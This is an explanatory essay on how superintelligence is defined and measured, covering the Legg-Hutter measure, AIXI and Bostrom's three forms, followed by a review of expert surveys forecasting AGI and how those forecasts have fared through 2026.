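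In their setup, an *agent* and an *environment* take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, which is a number that indicates how well things are going. The agent replies with an action, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

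where

- *π* (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment, a rule that determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
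- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
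- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent has two levers, and the same one always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward for choosing a different lever from last time. The third is chess. The complexities below are invented, and a real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits.

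| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lever pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternating levers | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.275** |

The chess program plays perfectly, but it scores less than a hundredth as much as a learner that can barely work two levers. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the real Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. If the learner could also remember its last move, its reward for alternating levers might rise from 0.4 to 0.9. That would add 0.0625 to its score, 64 times as much as perfect chess does.

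The measure therefore strongly favours breadth, as a measure of general intelligence should. But it is an awkward way to express how far a superintelligence would be above people. Each complex task has a tiny weight, so a machine could far surpass every human physicist and its score would barely rise. The human score is also unknown. Legg and Hutter thought it might not be especially high compared with some learning programs' scores, because so much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

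Legg and Hutter's formula does not include clock time. The environment waits for each action, so two machines that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second over each action and the other takes a year. A machine can raise its score by learning in fewer turns, but not by computing each turn faster. Real environments often do not wait. A driver who takes a minute to notice a red light has failed. To represent this, Legg and Hutter would have to build the delay into the environment or the agent.

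The weights are the most disputable part because they depend on the programming language used to write the shortest programs. In a language with a built-in one-word command for chess, the description of chess would be very short, so the chess program could score higher than the learner. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they acknowledge they have no elegant solution.

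Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their idea of measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The four numbers fit 2*k* and the longer formula equally well, so the preference for 10 has to come from an assumption about the world. That assumption has served people well, but anyone who rejects it would need to weight the environments differently and might rank the same machines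 differently.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is AIXI, whose theory Hutter worked out. AIXI starts by treating every environment in *E* as a possible description of the world, with the weights in the formula as its starting probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

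AIXI has the best average performance, but it does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after answering yes and loses it after answering no. Any intelligent player would say yes to the thirteenth note, but the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might survive. AIXI would presumably be shot, because nothing in the first twelve rounds indicated the danger.

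Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate the complexities it needs. To show that a program is the shortest that produces some result, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a day or a year, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Even if the complexities were known, planning would still be infeasible. With four possible actions per turn, there are about a trillion ways to choose the next twenty actions, even without counting the environment's possible responses.

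Programs can approximate AIXI and get closer to it with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues note that the simplest of these programs need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains. They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI starts with no knowledge of the actual world, so a model trained on much of the internet could easily beat it on a particular test. A fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data.

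The score cannot be calculated exactly either. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing the agent in a large sample of environments, each defined by a randomly generated program. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A machine could outperform people in different ways, which a score doesn't distinguish. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast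 as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Bostrom illustrates speed with a *whole brain emulation*, a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, he imagines one that runs 10,000 times faster than the original brain. It can read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and it experiences the fall of a dropped teacup as lasting several hours. Nothing in this description implies that the thesis would be better than the one the original person would have written in four years.

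*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a related case, in which digital minds live in a simulated world that runs faster and faster. The inhabitants might notice only that the outside world seemed to be slowing down. They would seem no more intelligent to one another than before.

Speed superintelligence can help with tasks that collective superintelligence barely speeds up, such as looking up a fact. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that even when work can be done in parallel, a fast enough mind could do all the parts in turn without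 losing time to meetings. People in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. Speed therefore seems the more flexible advantage, provided that the fast mind has the necessary knowledge.

Face blindness illustrates the difference between speed and quality in intelligence. People with this condition can see eyes and noses clearly but cannot recognize a friend by the face. If an emulation of such a person ran 10,000 times faster, it would still not recognize anyone at a glance. It might instead learn to identify people correctly by measuring the distances between features and comparing them with a list. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence partly by comparing people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. A quality superintelligence would have abilities that all humans lack.

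A national archive of ten million handwritten pages can illustrate the difference between collective and quality superintelligence. Ten thousand ordinary clerks could copy it out in a few weeks, while a lone genius working at human speed could not do it in a lifetime. But the genius might notice within a month that two sets of records contradict each other in a way that changes the history of a war. The clerks might never notice this, no matter how many more of them the archive hired.

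Bostrom calls the tasks that each form can do immediately its *direct reach*. He thinks the three forms have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually create the others. For example, a fast mind might spend a thousand subjective years learning how to build a better one. This assumes that the fast mind is capable of the research. The central difficulty with the speed claim is that extra time may not make up for a missing ability.

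*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes limiting an AI's memory and clock speed to keep it at or below human level, but concedes that an AI held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality. However, Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed, so a machine that produced one brilliant answer every thousand years would not qualify, even though few people would call it unintelligent.

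### Would any general system already be superintelligent?

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that human-level AI is at most equal to it and probably far below. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans are not general by this definition. Narrow programs can already tell a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a photograph of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and no unaided human seems able to learn to do either. A general machine could learn all these skills and every human skill, and could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence.

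Yampolskiy's conclusion more or less follows from his definition, but most people who write about AGI mean something else by "general". A machine that only matched the median human could fail to learn many things. There is still a gap between that machine and a superintelligence, but Yampolskiy uses "AGI" for the superintelligence rather than for the machine.

He also infers that the debate about how quickly AI will pass from AGI to superintelligence is settled "from definitions", in favour of a sudden jump. This is a mistake. If the two are identical, no time passes between them, but we can't tell from the definitions whether getting there from human-level AI would take a week or a century.

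Yampolskiy's definition of AGI may also be too strict for any real machine to meet. For any computer with a finite memory, one can imagine another with a larger memory that could learn a longer pattern, so no such computer would count as general. Yampolskiy limits AGI to skills that an agent can learn *efficiently*, which helps, but he does not specify how efficiently. On a strict reading, his AGI resembles AIXI more than anything a company could build. Being able to learn a skill is also different from having it. Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by performance, but a newly started machine that could learn anything might not yet be able to do much.

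To show that humans cannot learn some task, he suggests estimating how long learning it would take at human processing speed. If the estimate is more than 120 years, longer than almost anyone lives, he counts the task as out of human reach, even though a much faster computer might learn it in seconds. But people lack only the time to learn such a task, since the same brain running a thousand times faster could learn it. For these tasks, a speed superintelligence could therefore do what Bostrom's quality superintelligence does.

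Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The eye sends as much information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain's visual areas mostly connect neighbouring points, which the scrambling has separated. Running this brain faster would not rewire it, although its connections might adapt to some extent.

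A more modest version of the collapse argument is much stronger. No human is an expert in everything, so a machine at expert level in every field would combine abilities that no individual ever has. It could, for example, notice that a method from geology solves a problem in medicine. Many people would call that superintelligence, but it would not meet Good's definition, because it would only equal the experts in each field, and it might be far below DeepMind's threshold. It is therefore unclear exactly where superintelligence begins, but the tiers remain distinct.

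### What a superintelligence could not do

Even a superintelligence that met the highest standard would be unable to do many things. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A superintelligence that saw only the results of earlier tosses could do no better, because those results contain no further information about the next toss.

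Genewein and colleagues list several other limits. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, and factories take time to build. Experiments on living things, economies or the weather cannot run faster than the processes they study unless a simulation can replace them, so a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years could still take five years. Some questions are impossible for any computer to answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

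Other problems have answers that would take far too long to compute. An ASI could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an astronomically large tree of possible games. But it would not need perfect play to beat humans, since existing programs already play far better than any human by searching a tiny part of the tree and judging positions by approximate rules.

Such limits are therefore little help in judging whether an ASI could cure ageing or make fusion power practical. Ruling out such an achievement would require showing both that the problem is hard to solve exactly and that no good approximation exists. Genewein and colleagues point out that theorists know much less about approximations, and that for many problems, finding an approximation and running it may be the only way to learn how good one can be.

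## What experts forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

Computer scientists have been giving dates for human-level AI for more than half a century. In about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 of them in Britain and the United States, and the most common answer was that human-level AI was more than 50 years away. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes both polls before presenting its own survey.

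### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level" because they expected them to put some people off. Respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

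The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers can raise a mean substantially. These figures exclude respondents who ticked "never", 4% for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question.

| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
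| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the median for attendees of the AGI conferences, partly because they supplied 72 of the 170 answers. People who travel to a conference on AGI are more likely than most to think it is coming. The other groups' medians were eight to ten years later.

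### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, so its surveys are the best record of how opinion has changed. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added four more venues.

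AI Impacts defines HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and estimate when such machines would be feasible, whether or not anyone used them.

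A separate group of respondents answered a question about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Asked in | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 100 years away (median answer) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

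The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2016 figure for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the round's main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

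The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Müller and Bostrom mention a well-known complaint that predictions of AI tend to cluster around "25 years from now", whatever the year. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit that pattern, since the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

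Another team surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives their median forecast as 2060 for machines that can do almost all the tasks people do. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so most of the answers are not directly comparable with those from other surveys. The 2019 group expected narrower milestones sooner than the 2016 group did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they gave an AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had put that date at 2059.

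The headline dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to these points to get a probability for every year, then averages everyone's curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose half the respondents were certain that HLMI would come in 2035 and the other half were certain that it would come in 2100. The average would stay at 50% for 65 years, and if one person changed their mind, the headline date could move by decades. Real answers are more spread out than this, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

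### 2047 or 2116?

The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation at 2116. This 69-year gap is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a plumber or a judge's clerk does, so full automation should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and it was still 56 years in the December 2024 answers.

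Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap if many respondents thought a catastrophe was very likely.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they were asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon dealing with an unexpected bleed may give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.

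Some respondents may also have forecast adoption, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists reviewing the survey misread it this way, busy respondents probably did too.

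Grace and colleagues found a second framing effect, in which forecasts for the same milestone depended on whether the question fixed the probability or the year. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("When will there be a 50% chance?"). They gave the rest fixed years and asked for probabilities ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The published figure of 2047 combines these dates, roughly 2040 and 2057, by giving the two methods equal weight. Nobody knows which method is more accurate.

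The change between survey rounds is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts kept the wording of its questions nearly constant. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts. It began with more than 300 experts (including AI scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy), about 60 *superforecasters* (generalists with an excellent record in forecasting contests), and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

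Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

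The median expert and the median superforecaster both give this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

These dates assume AGI happens ("if it happens"), so the experts' overall forecast is later. With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and half of that chance falling before 2050, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. It would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. These estimates are rough, because medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply.

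The question also asks for a prediction of other people's opinions. In the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic objected to an earlier question that asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each of several scenarios, because the answers are not probabilities that the scenarios will happen. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will agree the conditions have been met. If a system met every condition and half the panel denied it, the correct answer would still be no. As the dispute over whether AGI has already arrived shows, such disagreement could delay a "yes" by years.

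The panel's expectations had risen only slightly since the summer of 2025. Panelists rate the impact they expect from AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working on AI safety and on other threats to humanity's survival, agreed to share their estimates. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, again whether or not it was adopted. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and no one gave a year later than 2045. Some respondents said they would have given an earlier date if the definition had left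 out physical jobs.

In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning when they expected AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. About 22%, or only 23 people, said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. The median answer is around 2030.

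### Why the dates are so far apart

The dates differ partly because the definitions do. The summit survey used a threshold of 90% of roles, while the AI Impacts survey used all occupations. The last tenth of occupations may be what delays full automation, so using the 90% threshold could bring the forecast date forward by decades.

Definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ, though. LEAP's version of AGI looks easier to reach than AI Impacts' HLMI, because it excludes physical work, can fail a tenth of tasks, and can cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than a person. Yet LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050, than AI Impacts' respondents, who gave 2042. LEAP also requires that AGI be on sale and convince most of the panel, which might add a few years, but the choice of respondents probably matters too. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that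 people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasts can vary widely with who is asked, even when the question is the same. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff see unreleased models and may be better informed, but they also chose to work at a company whose plans depend on rapid progress, and many stand to gain from it.

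Selection can bias these surveys in either direction. The safety leaders chose their careers because they thought the danger from AI was serious and close, so their early dates are no surprise. AI Impacts, by contrast, may survey too few of the people who have seen the newest systems. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest round, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its list. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In the 2023 round, people who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

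### From human level to far beyond

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, within two years or 30 years of HLMI, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answer was 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years. The groups disagreed more about this than about HLMI itself. The median 30-year estimate was 90% among attendees of the AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited authors.

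AI Impacts asked a similar question and two related ones. The most direct concerned the *intelligence explosion*, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Respondents read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

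| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

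The expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period, but researchers did not become any more confident that human-level machines would quickly lead to something far greater.

A median of "about even" can also give a false impression of agreement. In 2016, only 21% of respondents thought the argument had an about even chance of being correct. Another 12% thought it quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely, which was the most common answer.

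These answers are also hard to interpret because the two surveys define HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI equals a typical human in most professions, so it would still have to improve a lot to greatly surpass everyone. AI Impacts' HLMI already beats human workers at every task, which makes it superintelligent by some definitions, so the remaining step should look much shorter. But both groups gave a median of 10% for the first two years, and AI Impacts' respondents gave the lower figure for 30 years. Respondents may have been reacting to a general idea of "human level, then far beyond" without paying much attention to the definition.

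*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, when they assumed that AI had come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

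*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This could be because company researchers see more of what automation already does, or because university researchers are less influenced by the excitement.

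By October 2026, 26% of the Cybernews respondents thought AI could already speed up its own development in this way with little human help, but only 6% thought superintelligence existed. These answers are compatible, because a feedback loop can be weak or take years to have much effect.

The most dramatic forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, so Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. By this they mean, roughly,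 AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.

The AI Impacts argument requires technological progress in general to become more than ten times as fast, and a factor of 1.7 at one AI company is far below that. The 1.7 figure is some evidence that the feedback loop has started, but METR's range is wide and the loop could still level off. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors.

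### Did anyone ask about speed?

None of these surveys appears to have asked whether faster information processing makes a mind more intelligent. A few questions come close.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to select the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. "Faster computing hardware" was chosen by 37%, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for artificial neural networks. Respondents who chose hardware may have believed that a faster machine is a more intelligent one, or only that faster machines let researchers run more experiments.

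In 2023 AI Impacts asked people how much slower AI progress would have been if the past decade had brought only half as much of some input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less researcher effort or slower progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the popular story that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. They also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, since surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%. The question was also about cost, and cheaper computing can mean more chips without any chip being faster.

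Two other surveys asked whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Much of the past year's progress came after that survey, but in October 2026, 52% of the Cybernews respondents still thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were sufficient and 26% thought they might be.

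These answers suggest that many researchers doubt that scaling up current methods would be enough to produce AGI. They don't show whether researchers accept the speed claim, because scaling up usually means larger models and more training data as well as more computation. Someone could expect scaling to fail and still believe that an AGI would become more intelligent on a faster chip.

### How the forecasts have fared

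The forecasts of AGI itself are still unresolved, and most will remain so for years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, and its absence that year proves very little, since things with a 10% chance usually don't happen. Sarma and colleagues consider it a basic weakness of the field that too few forecasts have reached their target dates for anyone to tell which methods or people to trust. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, which human researchers directed, checked and revised.) Sarma and colleagues also find that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing trends have all moved towards earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*.

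The agreement between survey respondents and bettors on forecasting sites is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups read the same news and could be overreacting to it.

Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to check. In 2009, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040. To pass, a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. GPT-4.5 passed one version of the test about 15 years before 2040, so even these enthusiasts were too cautious.

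The worst miss was in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2050, 27 years away. Claude and Alpöge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. Alpöge guided the work, so the result doesn't quite match the question, and an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026. But the same respondents thought that even proving ordinary theorems worthy of a top journal would take 22 years.

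Shorter-term forecasts have also underestimated progress. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on it at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. This is the longest task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that any AI can complete with 80% reliability. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's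 median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

The forecast for 80% reliability was almost certainly too low, although METR's later week-long results don't strictly settle it because they come from an extended test and use METR's usual 50% reliability standard. The experts' prediction that an AI would reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030 also looks slow, and the public's median prediction of 2037 looks much slower.

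In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd published a broader check, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that figure by July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

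The AGI dates may be too late as well, but the forecasts that have come due are weak evidence of that. Most of them concern mathematics, programming and revenue. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes it easier for AI systems to practice. AGI also requires abilities that have improved more slowly, such as learning on the job over several months, and errors in forecasting mathematics are little help in predicting how long those will take. Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected AGI too soon. According to Müller and Bostrom, they moved quickly from the field's founding ideas in the 1950s to promising general human-level AI within a few decades.

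Individual forecasters have also reversed direction within a year. Voss reports that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. By August he gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he was among those who expected one in 2027. AGI and a superhuman AI researcher are different targets, so the three estimates are not all directly comparable. Even so, his estimates respond strongly to each new piece of evidence, and his stated uncertainty was always very wide. In January, the middle 80% of his probability for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

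Well-informed people still disagreed in their estimates in November 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

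Patel changed his mind in large part because of the results in mathematics, so his new view depends on whether the same methods will work for AI research. Testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks of expensive computation, while a computer can check a proof as soon as somebody has written it out in full. Erdil is more cautious than Patel, but his median of 2040 for full automation is still ten years earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave in the spring for AGI, which would only have to do desk work.

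## The argument from speed, premise by premise

Forecasters who expect machines to go far beyond human ability need some account of how that would happen. One popular answer is that a human-level machine would only have to run faster. In its most defensible form, the argument is:

1. A machine can have all the abilities of a capable human thinker.
2. The same processing can run much faster on electronic hardware than it does in a brain.
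3. A thinker that does a year's work in an hour is more intelligent than one that needs the whole year, or as good as more intelligent.
4. Therefore, human-level AI will soon become superhuman.

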